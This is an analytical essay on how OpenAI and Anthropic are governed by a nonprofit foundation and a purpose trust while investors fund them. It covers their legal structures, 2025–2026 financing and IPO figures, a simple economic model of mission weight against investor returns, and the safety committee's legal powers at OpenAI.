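# The objectives and incentives of nonprofit-governed AI labs funded by investors

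## How nonprofits and trusts came to govern investor-funded AI labs

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the leading AI developers. Both are for-profit companies that have sold shares worth tens of billions of dollars, but in each, a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. At OpenAI that body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A *mission-governed lab* is any AI company in which a charity or trust with a public mission can choose some or all of the directors while investors supply the capital.

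OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Such statements are easy to make. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation, describes its mission in much the same words (Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Google DeepMind in who appoints the people in charge, which depends on a handful of legal forms.

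### The legal forms

A nonprofit is an organisation without owners. It can charge for its services, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the *nondistribution constraint* in 1980. He explained that donors often cannot check what an organisation does with their money, and can trust it more readily if nobody in charge can pocket what is left over. Because a share is a claim on the surplus, a nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself and has to live on donations, fees and loans. It can, however, own part of an ordinary company, which is free to pay its other shareholders. OpenAI has relied on this kind of arrangement since 2019.

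A nonprofit has no owners who can sue its managers, so someone else has to represent the people it is meant to serve. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the state's attorney general does this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay dividends, but its directors must weigh different things from those of an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in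 its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors can claim to have struck a balance whether they give up a tenth of the profit for the public benefit or almost none. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public who loses out cannot.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as the grandchildren of whoever set it up. In a *purpose trust*, they hold it to advance a stated purpose instead. Anthropic's LTBT is a purpose trust that holds a special class of Anthropic shares.

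Those shares are useful because company law lets a company separate votes from profits. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company's charter can create classes of stock that carry only one. Anthropic's Class T stock, which the trust holds, elects a majority of the board and carries no right to profits. Its Class N stock has the same claim on profits as the ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as mainly strategic business partners. The co-founders also hold one share, through a company of their own, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. OpenAI also uses a special class of stock for control. Its Foundation appoints the directors through shares that are also called Class N but are otherwise unlike Anthropic's non-voting stock.

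### OpenAI, from charity to public benefit corporation

A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by pledged donations. Its leaders concluded that donations would never pay for the computing their research required, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary was *capped-profit*, meaning that investors' returns had an upper limit and anything above it went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later, and supplied much of the computing. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, and the capped-profit arrangement lasted until 2025.

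In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has reason to overstate its influence, but OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with both offices when it announced the decision.

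Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI announced its recapitalisation, a restructuring of its ownership, the same day. As a condition of not objecting, Jennings obtained safety commitments, including one that lets a committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of a model. Investors now hold stock, and their profits are no longer capped. Immediately after the recapitalisation, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Only the Foundation can appoint and remove directors, even though its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's. OpenAI has since raised a great deal of capital, and each sale of new shares reduces the percentage held by existing shareholders who do not buy.

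### Anthropic, a trust in place of a charity

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, by most accounts because they thought OpenAI was commercialising its work too fast and its safety measures were not keeping up. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. The founders set up the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC) rather than a nonprofit, and this let them sell shares from the beginning.

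Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They now elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's final prospectus.

Amazon and Google became major investors in Anthropic in the same year. Both also sell it computing, and Google builds competing AI models. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after Anthropic's stock market listing, before a slight dilution from extra shares that the underwriting banks bought. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but their Class N stock gives them no say in general shareholder votes.

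Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, the company and a few existing holders had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. They sold 980 million at $83, and the banks then used their option to buy another 147 million. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) valued the offering at $81.3 billion without the option, a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. With the option, the public offering came to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside it.

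Some of this money had already been offered or promised to Anthropic. Google's purchase of about $10 billion used half of its remaining financing offer, as Zinner explains, and the $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD also counted toward an earlier promise. Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so part of what they paid for their shares is likely to return to them as sales.

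### Why frontier AI needs outside capital

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Answering customers' requests takes more, and a lab has to order the capacity well before it earns anything from it. Figures for July to September 2026 give an idea of the scale. Anthropic's come from its filings, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so its figures come from press reports, with revenue from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and the loss from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

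| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Revenue against a year earlier | almost 3 times | about 12 times |
| Operating result | not public | loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of 15% of revenue |

The bottom row is the fairer comparison because OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, which leaves out certain costs (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's adjusted results exclude stock-based pay and charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and OpenAI's may exclude different costs. But no plausible difference in method would close the gap between the two companies, because OpenAI spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it took in.

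In October OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion. Landymore notes that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Axios reported that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The two companies' revenues are therefore probably closer together than $10 billion and $17 billion.

Anthropic's net loss makes its business look far worse than it is. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that loss, $94 billion is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as the company grew more valuable, so did the notes. That increase counts as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss over the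 same nine months, which Lévesque takes from the filing, was $1.26 billion.

Despite this small loss, Anthropic still needs investors because of what it has promised to spend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so running the company had used very little of the investors' money. But its spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, total $895.4 billion, and ABC News reported that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The total is about six times the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Nolan gives for the end of September. Adding the listing's proceeds, about $117 billion after fees, still covers less than a third of the commitments.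 Customers or further investors will have to supply the rest, though over a long period.

Capital also helps a lab buy computing more cheaply. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to capacity it bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Suppliers presumably want a lab to have large reserves before they sign such long contracts. A lab that turned away outside money would then have less computing than its rivals and pay more per unit.

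OpenAI's need is more immediate because it has losses to cover every quarter. Investors committed $122 billion to it in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its next round at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, and the round was still open on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). About $11 billion had come in by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The full $20 billion would cover five to six months of adjusted operating losses at the latest rate.

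OpenAI has not yet gone public and is now expected to do so in the first half of 2027. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that the state of the markets was not the reason for the delay. Anthropic's listing is consistent with that report. In the same autumn that OpenAI was lowering its target, Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above the range it had set. A trust elected most of Anthropic's board, but this did not stop investors from buying into the largest listing on record.

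### Why compare a foundation with a trust

Only OpenAI is governed by a nonprofit; Anthropic has a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI at the recapitalisation, so it has more to spend on its mission when the company's value rises, and it also loses money when a decision costs the company money. The LTBT's shares carry no economic rights, so its trustees neither gain nor lose when Anthropic's stock moves. This keeps the share price from influencing their judgement, but it also leaves the trust without wealth of its own to spend for the public benefit.

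The two companies are nonetheless similar enough to judge by the same tests. Both are Delaware PBCs with missions about humanity as a whole, and both separate the power to choose directors from the right to profits. They sell similar products to the same customers and share some investors. Microsoft, for example, held about 27% of OpenAI after the recapitalisation and was among the buyers of Anthropic's Class N stock in November 2026.

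Observers disagree about what these arrangements achieve. Lévesque, who compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, argues that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of financial interest. Jennings, by contrast, described the structure she had negotiated at OpenAI as one that requires "primacy for safety and security". The dispute is over what a lab maximises in practice when a body with a public mission picks its directors but investors will fund the next data centre only if they expect a return. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported some regulation of their own industry, and it is not obvious whether they do so because binding rules serve the mission or because the rules would burden their competitors more.

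## What such a lab could be maximising: a simple model

An *objective function* describes what an organisation tries to maximise and how it trades one aim against another. Economists usually assume that an ordinary company maximises profit, but they have no such default for a nonprofit. Horwitz and Nichols, in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, describe several decades of conflicting theories that empirical research had not settled, partly because the theories are hard to test. A mission-governed lab is even harder to model because it has both a nonprofit or trust at the top and shareholders underneath. The older theories are still a good place to start, because it is fairly easy to see which of their assumptions fail once a lab has investors.

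### Nonprofits without investors

In 1980, Hansmann explained donors' trust in nonprofits as a response to *contract failure*. Someone who gives money to a relief agency to feed people abroad never sees the meals, and a contract would not help much because the donor could not show a court what went wrong. The donor relies on the nondistribution constraint instead. The theory explains why nonprofits exist but not what their managers pursue instead of profit. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the case for extra trust, concluding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies.

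The economist Joseph Newhouse argued in *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions* (1969) that the managers of a nonprofit hospital maximise a mix of quantity and quality. They value quantity because the hospital gets gifts and tax privileges for serving the public. They value quality because doctors want good equipment and because trustees, who cannot judge managers by profit, judge them by the hospital's prestige, which depends mostly on how good the care is. The hospital has to cover its costs from fees and whatever subsidy it receives, so the managers choose the combination they like best among those it can afford. Money that a company would have paid out as profit goes into treating more patients or improving their care.

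Newhouse did not think this combination would usually be the best one for the public. He expected too much expensive care and too little of the cheaper kind that some patients would have preferred. As evidence he cited a commission's figures on 777 American hospitals equipped for open-heart surgery. About 30% of them did no such operations in the year studied, and 87% of the rest did fewer than one a week. He suspected that hospitals had the equipment partly for the prestige of owning it. The people who run an AI lab may want the most capable model for much the same reason, whether or not anyone makes money from it.

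Staff are another possible beneficiary. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) pointed out that nonprofits have no powerful shareholders, face no takeovers, and have boards that rarely answer to anyone outside. He expected many of them to end up resembling workers' cooperatives, limited mainly by the need to compete in outside markets.

The third theory, from Glaeser and Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), shows why even a completely selfish founder might choose the nonprofit form. In their model, the founder collects the price first and chooses the quality afterwards, and no court can check it. Skimping saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. Suppose that, to the founder, this harm is as bad as losing $10 for every unit of quality left out. The owner of a for-profit company keeps each dollar saved, and so improves the product only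 as long as the next unit of quality costs less than $10. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as nicer offices or shorter hours. If a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents to the founder, saving money is half as attractive, so the founder keeps improving the product until the next unit costs $20.

Let *c′(q)* be the cost of the next unit of quality, *b* the founder's personal loss from leaving it out, and *d* the value to the founder of a dollar of perquisites, which is less than 1. The for-profit founder stops raising quality where *c′(q) = b*, and the nonprofit founder stops at a higher quality, where *c′(q) = b/d*. Buyers can foresee this and will pay more, and the higher price may make up for the profit the nonprofit founder cannot take home.

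So the nonprofit form commits a founder to weak profit incentives. It may also be a signal, because buyers who cannot see how much a founder cares about quality can infer it from the profit the founder gives up. Glaeser and Shleifer mention signalling but do not model it. Their model also implies that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, since the founder would give up too much. They think the need for donations is probably the strongest reason to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's history roughly fits, since it added its for-profit arm once donations were no longer enough.

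### Which assumptions fail when investors hold shares

In all three theories, nobody can take the surplus out as cash, which is no longer true once outside investors hold equity. The Foundation's directors still cannot pocket its share of OpenAI's profits, but the other shareholders, including the employees who make many of the daily decisions, can spend theirs as they like. The nondistribution constraint never applied to Anthropic. It has a group of trustees without a financial stake, which is a weaker version of the same device. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that a board of people who cannot enjoy the perquisites, or do not care to, strengthens a nonprofit's commitment to quality. But in their model that board governs a nonprofit, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect most of the board of a company whose managers and staff own stock.

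Newhouse's hospital only has to break even. It can use a gift to treat more patients or buy better equipment, and it never has to pay the gift back. Investors in a lab, however, compare the return they expect from it with what they could get elsewhere. The lab therefore has to do better than break even, and how much better depends partly on the returns its competitors offer.

Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that the founder cannot later convert the nonprofit into a company and take the profits. If the founder could do this, the commitment would be worth little to anyone who relied on it. OpenAI's recapitalisation differed from such a conversion because the nonprofit received stock, but it showed that the limit on investors' profits could be renegotiated.

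For AI safety, the most important assumption in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is that buyers want quality and will pay for it, which is why the founder gains from committing to it. This holds for some safety work. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that does not leak its customers' data. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victim was probably never a customer of the lab, and no customer had much reason to pay to prevent the attack. Glaeser and Shleifer predict that for-profit firms will dominate the market where buyers do not value the hidden quality. A nonprofit hospital can use its surplus to fund quality that buyers do not value, but a lab with investors can use only what remains after the investors have received enough.

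### Mission, profit and the funding constraint

Economists who study health care usually treat quality and financial return as a provider's two main objectives, though Miller, Zeckhauser and Eggleston note that some treat one of them as a constraint. For a mission-governed lab it helps to do both. Let the lab maximise

U = wM + (1 − w)P

where *M* is what a decision does for the mission, *P* is the profit it brings investors, and *w* is the weight on the mission, between 0 and 1. A pure profit maximiser has *w* = 0 and a pure mission lab has *w* = 1. The *funding constraint* is that investors must expect at least the return they could get elsewhere, or they will not supply capital. If *R* is the least they will accept, the lab must choose something with *P* ≥ *R*. *Slack* is the value a lab can spend on its mission after meeting this constraint.

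OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the funding constraint in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, writing that the recapitalisation would "enable us to raise the capital required to accomplish our mission".

The law on public benefit corporations requires directors to give the mission some weight but does not fix *w*. Under a stricter rule at OpenAI, directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, stresses. On paper, *w* = 1 for these decisions. But the rule does not change *R*, because directors who ignore shareholders' interests when they vote on a release will still need somebody to pay for the next data centre.

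Adding *M* to *P* requires valuing the mission in dollars, which nobody knows how to do precisely. People also disagree about what belongs in *M*. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. If being first counts towards the mission, a fast release raises *M* as well as *P*, and a lab with *w* = 1 will hurry just as a profit maximiser does. An outsider who sees a lab rushing therefore cannot conclude that it only wants money.

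### An invented example: delaying a release

Suppose a lab has finished a model and could use more time to test it. Immediate release is worth $30 billion to investors, each month of delay costs them $2 billion, and they must expect at least $20 billion. These figures are invented. A pure profit maximiser releases the model immediately, because delay costs money and the testing is worth nothing to it. A pure mission lab has $10 billion of slack (30 − 20), so it can delay release by up to 5 months (10 ÷ 2).

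Now suppose rival labs offer investors better terms, so the mission lab's investors must expect $28 billion. Slack falls to $2 billion and the lab can afford only 1 month, even though its values have not changed.

Most labs presumably fall between the two extremes. Suppose that testing is worth $7 billion to the mission in the first month and $6 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion in the next four, because early tests find the worst faults. Such a lab tests for another month if *w* times that month's benefit is more than (1 − *w*) times $2 billion, provided it can still satisfy its investors.

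| Weight on the mission (w) | Delay if investors need $20bn | Delay if they need $28bn | Delay if they need $30bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 1/5 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 1/3 | 3 months | 1 month | 0 months |
| 1/2 | 4 months | 1 month | 0 months |
| 1 | 5 months | 1 month | 0 months |

If a lab has $10 billion of slack, an observer can learn something about its motives from how long it waits to release. With $2 billion, a lab that puts a third of its weight on the mission waits exactly as long as one that cares only about the mission. With no slack, all five labs release immediately, so an observer can't infer their motives from the wait.

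Even then it may not reveal whether a lab cares about its mission. The lab with *w* = 1/5 does, but it would delay only if a month of testing were worth more than $8 billion, so from outside it looks like a pure profit maximiser. In practice, a pure profit maximiser might also hold back a faulty model to protect its brand or avoid lawsuits. The informative cases are those in which a lab had money to spare and gave some of it up.

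The same model offers one explanation of *amoral drift*, the tendency of companies with social aims to move towards profit because markets reward those who do. If *R* rises while *w* stays the same, a lab can drift without anyone in it changing their mind. Slack also shrinks when the business does badly. If the release were worth $22 billion instead of $30 billion, and investors still needed $20 billion, the mission lab could again delay by only 1 month. A higher cost of delay has a similar effect. At $5 billion a month, which is plausible if a rival is about to release something comparable, $10 billion of slack allows a delay of only 2 months.

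The funding constraint applies mainly when a lab raises money, not at every moment as the example assumes. Investors who have already paid are like Glaeser and Shleifer's buyer, who pays first and learns the quality later. Holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, for instance, have almost no votes they could use to oppose a delay. A lab could therefore take the money and then be more cautious than its investors expected. It probably could not do this often, because investors who felt misled would ask for better terms next time or decline to invest.

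This suggests that a lab with plenty of cash has more slack than one that must soon raise money again. If so, Anthropic had more slack in the autumn of 2026 than OpenAI, because it had the proceeds of its listing while OpenAI was still trying to fill its latest round. Anthropic's choices in this period should therefore be more informative than OpenAI's, although its spending commitments may use up the slack quite quickly.

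### What the nonprofit could receive, before and after 2025

So far the model has assumed that the body at the top of the lab has no financial stake. This is accurate for Anthropic's trust, but OpenAI's nonprofit has always had a claim on the company's profits, and the recapitalisation changed the form of that claim.

Let *V* be the total value OpenAI eventually has available to divide, and *C* the sum of the investors' caps. Under the capped-profit arrangement, the nonprofit had a claim to any value above *C*, or max(*V* − *C*, 0). In October 2025 it exchanged this claim for about 26% of the stock, worth 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which gives *V* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*. Above that, the old claim is worth more. OpenAI has not published the total of the caps, so the $1 trillion used for *C* here is also an invented figure.

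| Value of OpenAI (V) | Old claim: max(V − C, 0) | New claim: 0.26V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new claim gives the nonprofit something whenever the company is worth anything, whereas the old claim gave it nothing in most of those outcomes and nearly all the value in the most extreme ones. Not For Private Gain regards the loss of the cap as serious because the cap limited investors' influence in exactly those futures where OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful, but it credits the new arrangement with letting the nonprofit start spending sooner.

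The nonprofit's old and new claims also give it different incentives to take risks. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a safe plan that makes it worth $1 trillion for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth half as much on average. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would get nothing from the safe plan and an average of $400 billion from the gamble, so it would have had a financial reason to gamble. Under the new claim, it gets $260 billion from the safe plan and an average of $130 billion from the gamble, so the safe plan is better for it financially. The old claim resembled a stock option, which, by a standard result in finance, is worth more when the share price swings more widely. Capped investors would have preferred the safe plan, which would have given them $1 trillion, compared with an average of $100 billion from the gamble.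 Both sides now own ordinary stock, so they have the same financial reason to prefer the safe plan.

The old claim could have made the nonprofit either more or less cautious about safety than the new one does, depending on the chance that OpenAI would exceed the caps. In the earlier example, each month of delay costs $2 billion. If OpenAI was sure to stay below the caps, a delay cost the nonprofit nothing, because investors would have received all the lost profit. If OpenAI was sure to exceed them, the nonprofit bore the whole $2 billion. Under the new claim, it bears 26% of the cost, or $520 million a month, in either case. The nonprofit's expected cost of delay was therefore lower under the old claim if the chance of exceeding the caps was below 26%, and higher if the chance was above that.

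A charity might not care about losing money for its own sake, but it could have spent the money on its mission. When the deal closed, Taylor said that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more the better the company does, and that the stake will pay for its philanthropy (quoted in Nolan, 2025). In the model, some of *P* is converted into *M*. A foundation that cared only about the mission would therefore still count the $520 million against each month of delay, which Anthropic's trustees would not have to do. In the example, counting that loss would not change the foundation's decision, since even the fifth month of testing was worth $1 billion, but it might where the benefits of waiting are small or doubtful.

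Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends largely on how likely the extreme outcomes are. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argued that it did not, because it had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The invented figures show how he could be right even if OpenAI was worth less than the caps at the time. Suppose it will end up worth either $5 trillion or $1 trillion. The old claim is worth more on average if the chance of $5 trillion is above about 9%, and someone who takes AGI seriously may well put it higher. But investors wanted the cap gone, and Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions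 on raising capital. If OpenAI could not have raised enough money with the cap in place, *V* would have been lower under the old arrangement, and comparing the two claims at the same *V* overstates the value of the old one.

OpenAI answered the complaint about price by saying that the Foundation also holds a *warrant*, a right to further shares if certain conditions are met. The formula 0.26*V* leaves it out. OpenAI described the condition as the share price rising more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not announce the number of shares. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stock at about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. Ten times that is $5 trillion, so the warrant would start to matter at roughly the bottom row of the table, and would restore a little of the Foundation's incentive under the old claim to seek extreme outcomes.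 The warrant is a sizeable part of what the Foundation owns. At the end of 2025, rights to shares made up $26.8 billion of the Foundation's $167 billion interest in OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Some of the other simplifications have the opposite effect. The Foundation's 26% stake shrinks as OpenAI sells new shares. At 20%, its share of $5 trillion would be $1 trillion, and the old claim would overtake the new one at 1.25*C* instead of 1.35*C*. But *C* would also have grown under the old arrangement, because each new investor would have brought another cap. The formulas also treat *V* as a single sum divided on one day, whereas the old claim would have paid out over many years, and only after the investors had received their share. Neither formula includes the value of the right to appoint OpenAI's directors,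 which the Foundation kept.

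## The case that legal control keeps the mission first

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe profit as a means to something else. OpenAI says it sells products and shares because the mission costs more than donors would ever give. Any company could say something similar about itself, so the better defence of these labs is based on who holds which legal powers. Investors supply the money but do not choose most of the directors. Those who do have either a duty to the mission or no stake in the profits, and neither investors nor managers can easily take away their power to choose. If all this holds, a lab can keep to its mission even when its executives are tempted not to.

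A power of this kind may also influence managers even if no one visibly uses it. Managers who know a committee could halt a release have a reason to do the testing beforehand, so a lack of public clashes would not prove that the power has no effect.

### The OpenAI Foundation's hold on the board

Most of what is known about OpenAI's arrangements comes from a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalisation. California has a say because the nonprofit does business and holds charitable assets there. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained similar commitments after hiring outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal.

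Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N control shares, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up. An investor who wants a more commercial company board therefore has to persuade the nonprofit to appoint one.

However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the company's shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worries that investors could use this power to remove directors who care too much about the mission.

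Removing directors against the Foundation's wishes would be hard at present. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the recapitalisation, and others owned 74%. If every share carries one vote, about 90% of the other shareholders' votes would be needed to reach two-thirds of the total (66.7 ÷ 74). That figure would fall to about 83% if new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%. Even if the other shareholders succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements and could pick people with the same views, so investors could disrupt the board but not choose its members.

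Paragraph 7 is meant to keep OpenAI from escaping the nonprofit's control by changing its own rules. OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, or amend its corporate governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to issue more control shares or create other stock that can vote on directors, except for Class B stock, which it can use to pay for acquisitions. Without these vetoes, OpenAI could have sold investors a new class of shares with votes for directors, or merged into a company with no mission.

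The nonprofit still has less control than it did before 2025. It used to manage the business directly and could in principle overrule any decision, but now it chooses the people who manage the business and approves certain decisions. Not For Private Gain calls this "a significant downgrade", although it says the result is better than OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

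The most damaging objection to the Foundation's power over the company's board is that nearly the same people sat on both boards. When the deal closed, only one nonprofit director did not also sit on the company's board. The power to dismiss company directors is of little use to the Foundation if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. To address this, the attorneys general required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, by 28 October 2026. They also required annual training on the different duties of each seat, which the company's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. Two nonprofit-only directors can ask difficult questions but can't outvote the rest, and annual training probably won't change how directors vote.

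Defenders of legal control can partly answer that the overlap matters less where both seats carry the same duty, as they do on questions of safety.

### Who decides on safety at OpenAI

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other things. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum makes an exception for "safety and security issues", on which OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate vary the usual powers of a board.

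A director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards therefore has the same duty on each when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The duties differ on pricing, fundraising or acquisitions, where the company's directors may weigh the shareholders' interests but the nonprofit's directors must still serve the mission.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 add a body that can act on this duty, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It belongs to the nonprofit's board, so the company can't abolish it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit that release. Otherwise, managers who had passed every test in their written safety rules could argue that the committee had no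 grounds to stop them.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair at the time of the recapitalisation. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety.

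A committee of part-time directors could still depend on whatever the managers choose to tell it. Paragraph 13 helps by requiring the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this to have a model retested by people it chooses. But if it borrowed OpenAI's employees, they would be checking the work of their colleagues and bosses.

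It is much less clear what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum refers to safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment", and bases the committee's authority on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain notes that this resolution is not public. Stopping a model that could help someone make a biological weapon plainly counts. Signing a computing contract so large that OpenAI has to release models faster to pay for it probably doesn't, although it might do more harm to safety than any single release. Not For Private Gain also regrets that the mission-only duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might conflict with the mission just as sharply.

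The defence can reply that vague wording favours a committee that wants to use its powers, because almost everything a frontier lab does has some bearing on safety. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalisation, which makes it harder for the company to narrow the right later. The public cannot read the contract, but OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendment to it, and the nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore have to trust the attorney general to notice if the committee loses its powers, which is better than trusting OpenAI but not as good as reading the contract themselves.

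Another weakness is that directors can accept the companies' own argument that profit is a means to the mission. Suppose releasing a model now would bring in money for next year's safety research. A director who may consider only the mission could still count that money, because the mission needs it. Paragraph 8 stops directors from considering how a delay would harm shareholders, but they can still consider how the lost money would harm the mission. For a lab that must keep raising capital, the two considerations may lead to similar decisions. The rule works much better against a director who openly favours investors than against one who sincerely believes that OpenAI's commercial success is good for humanity.

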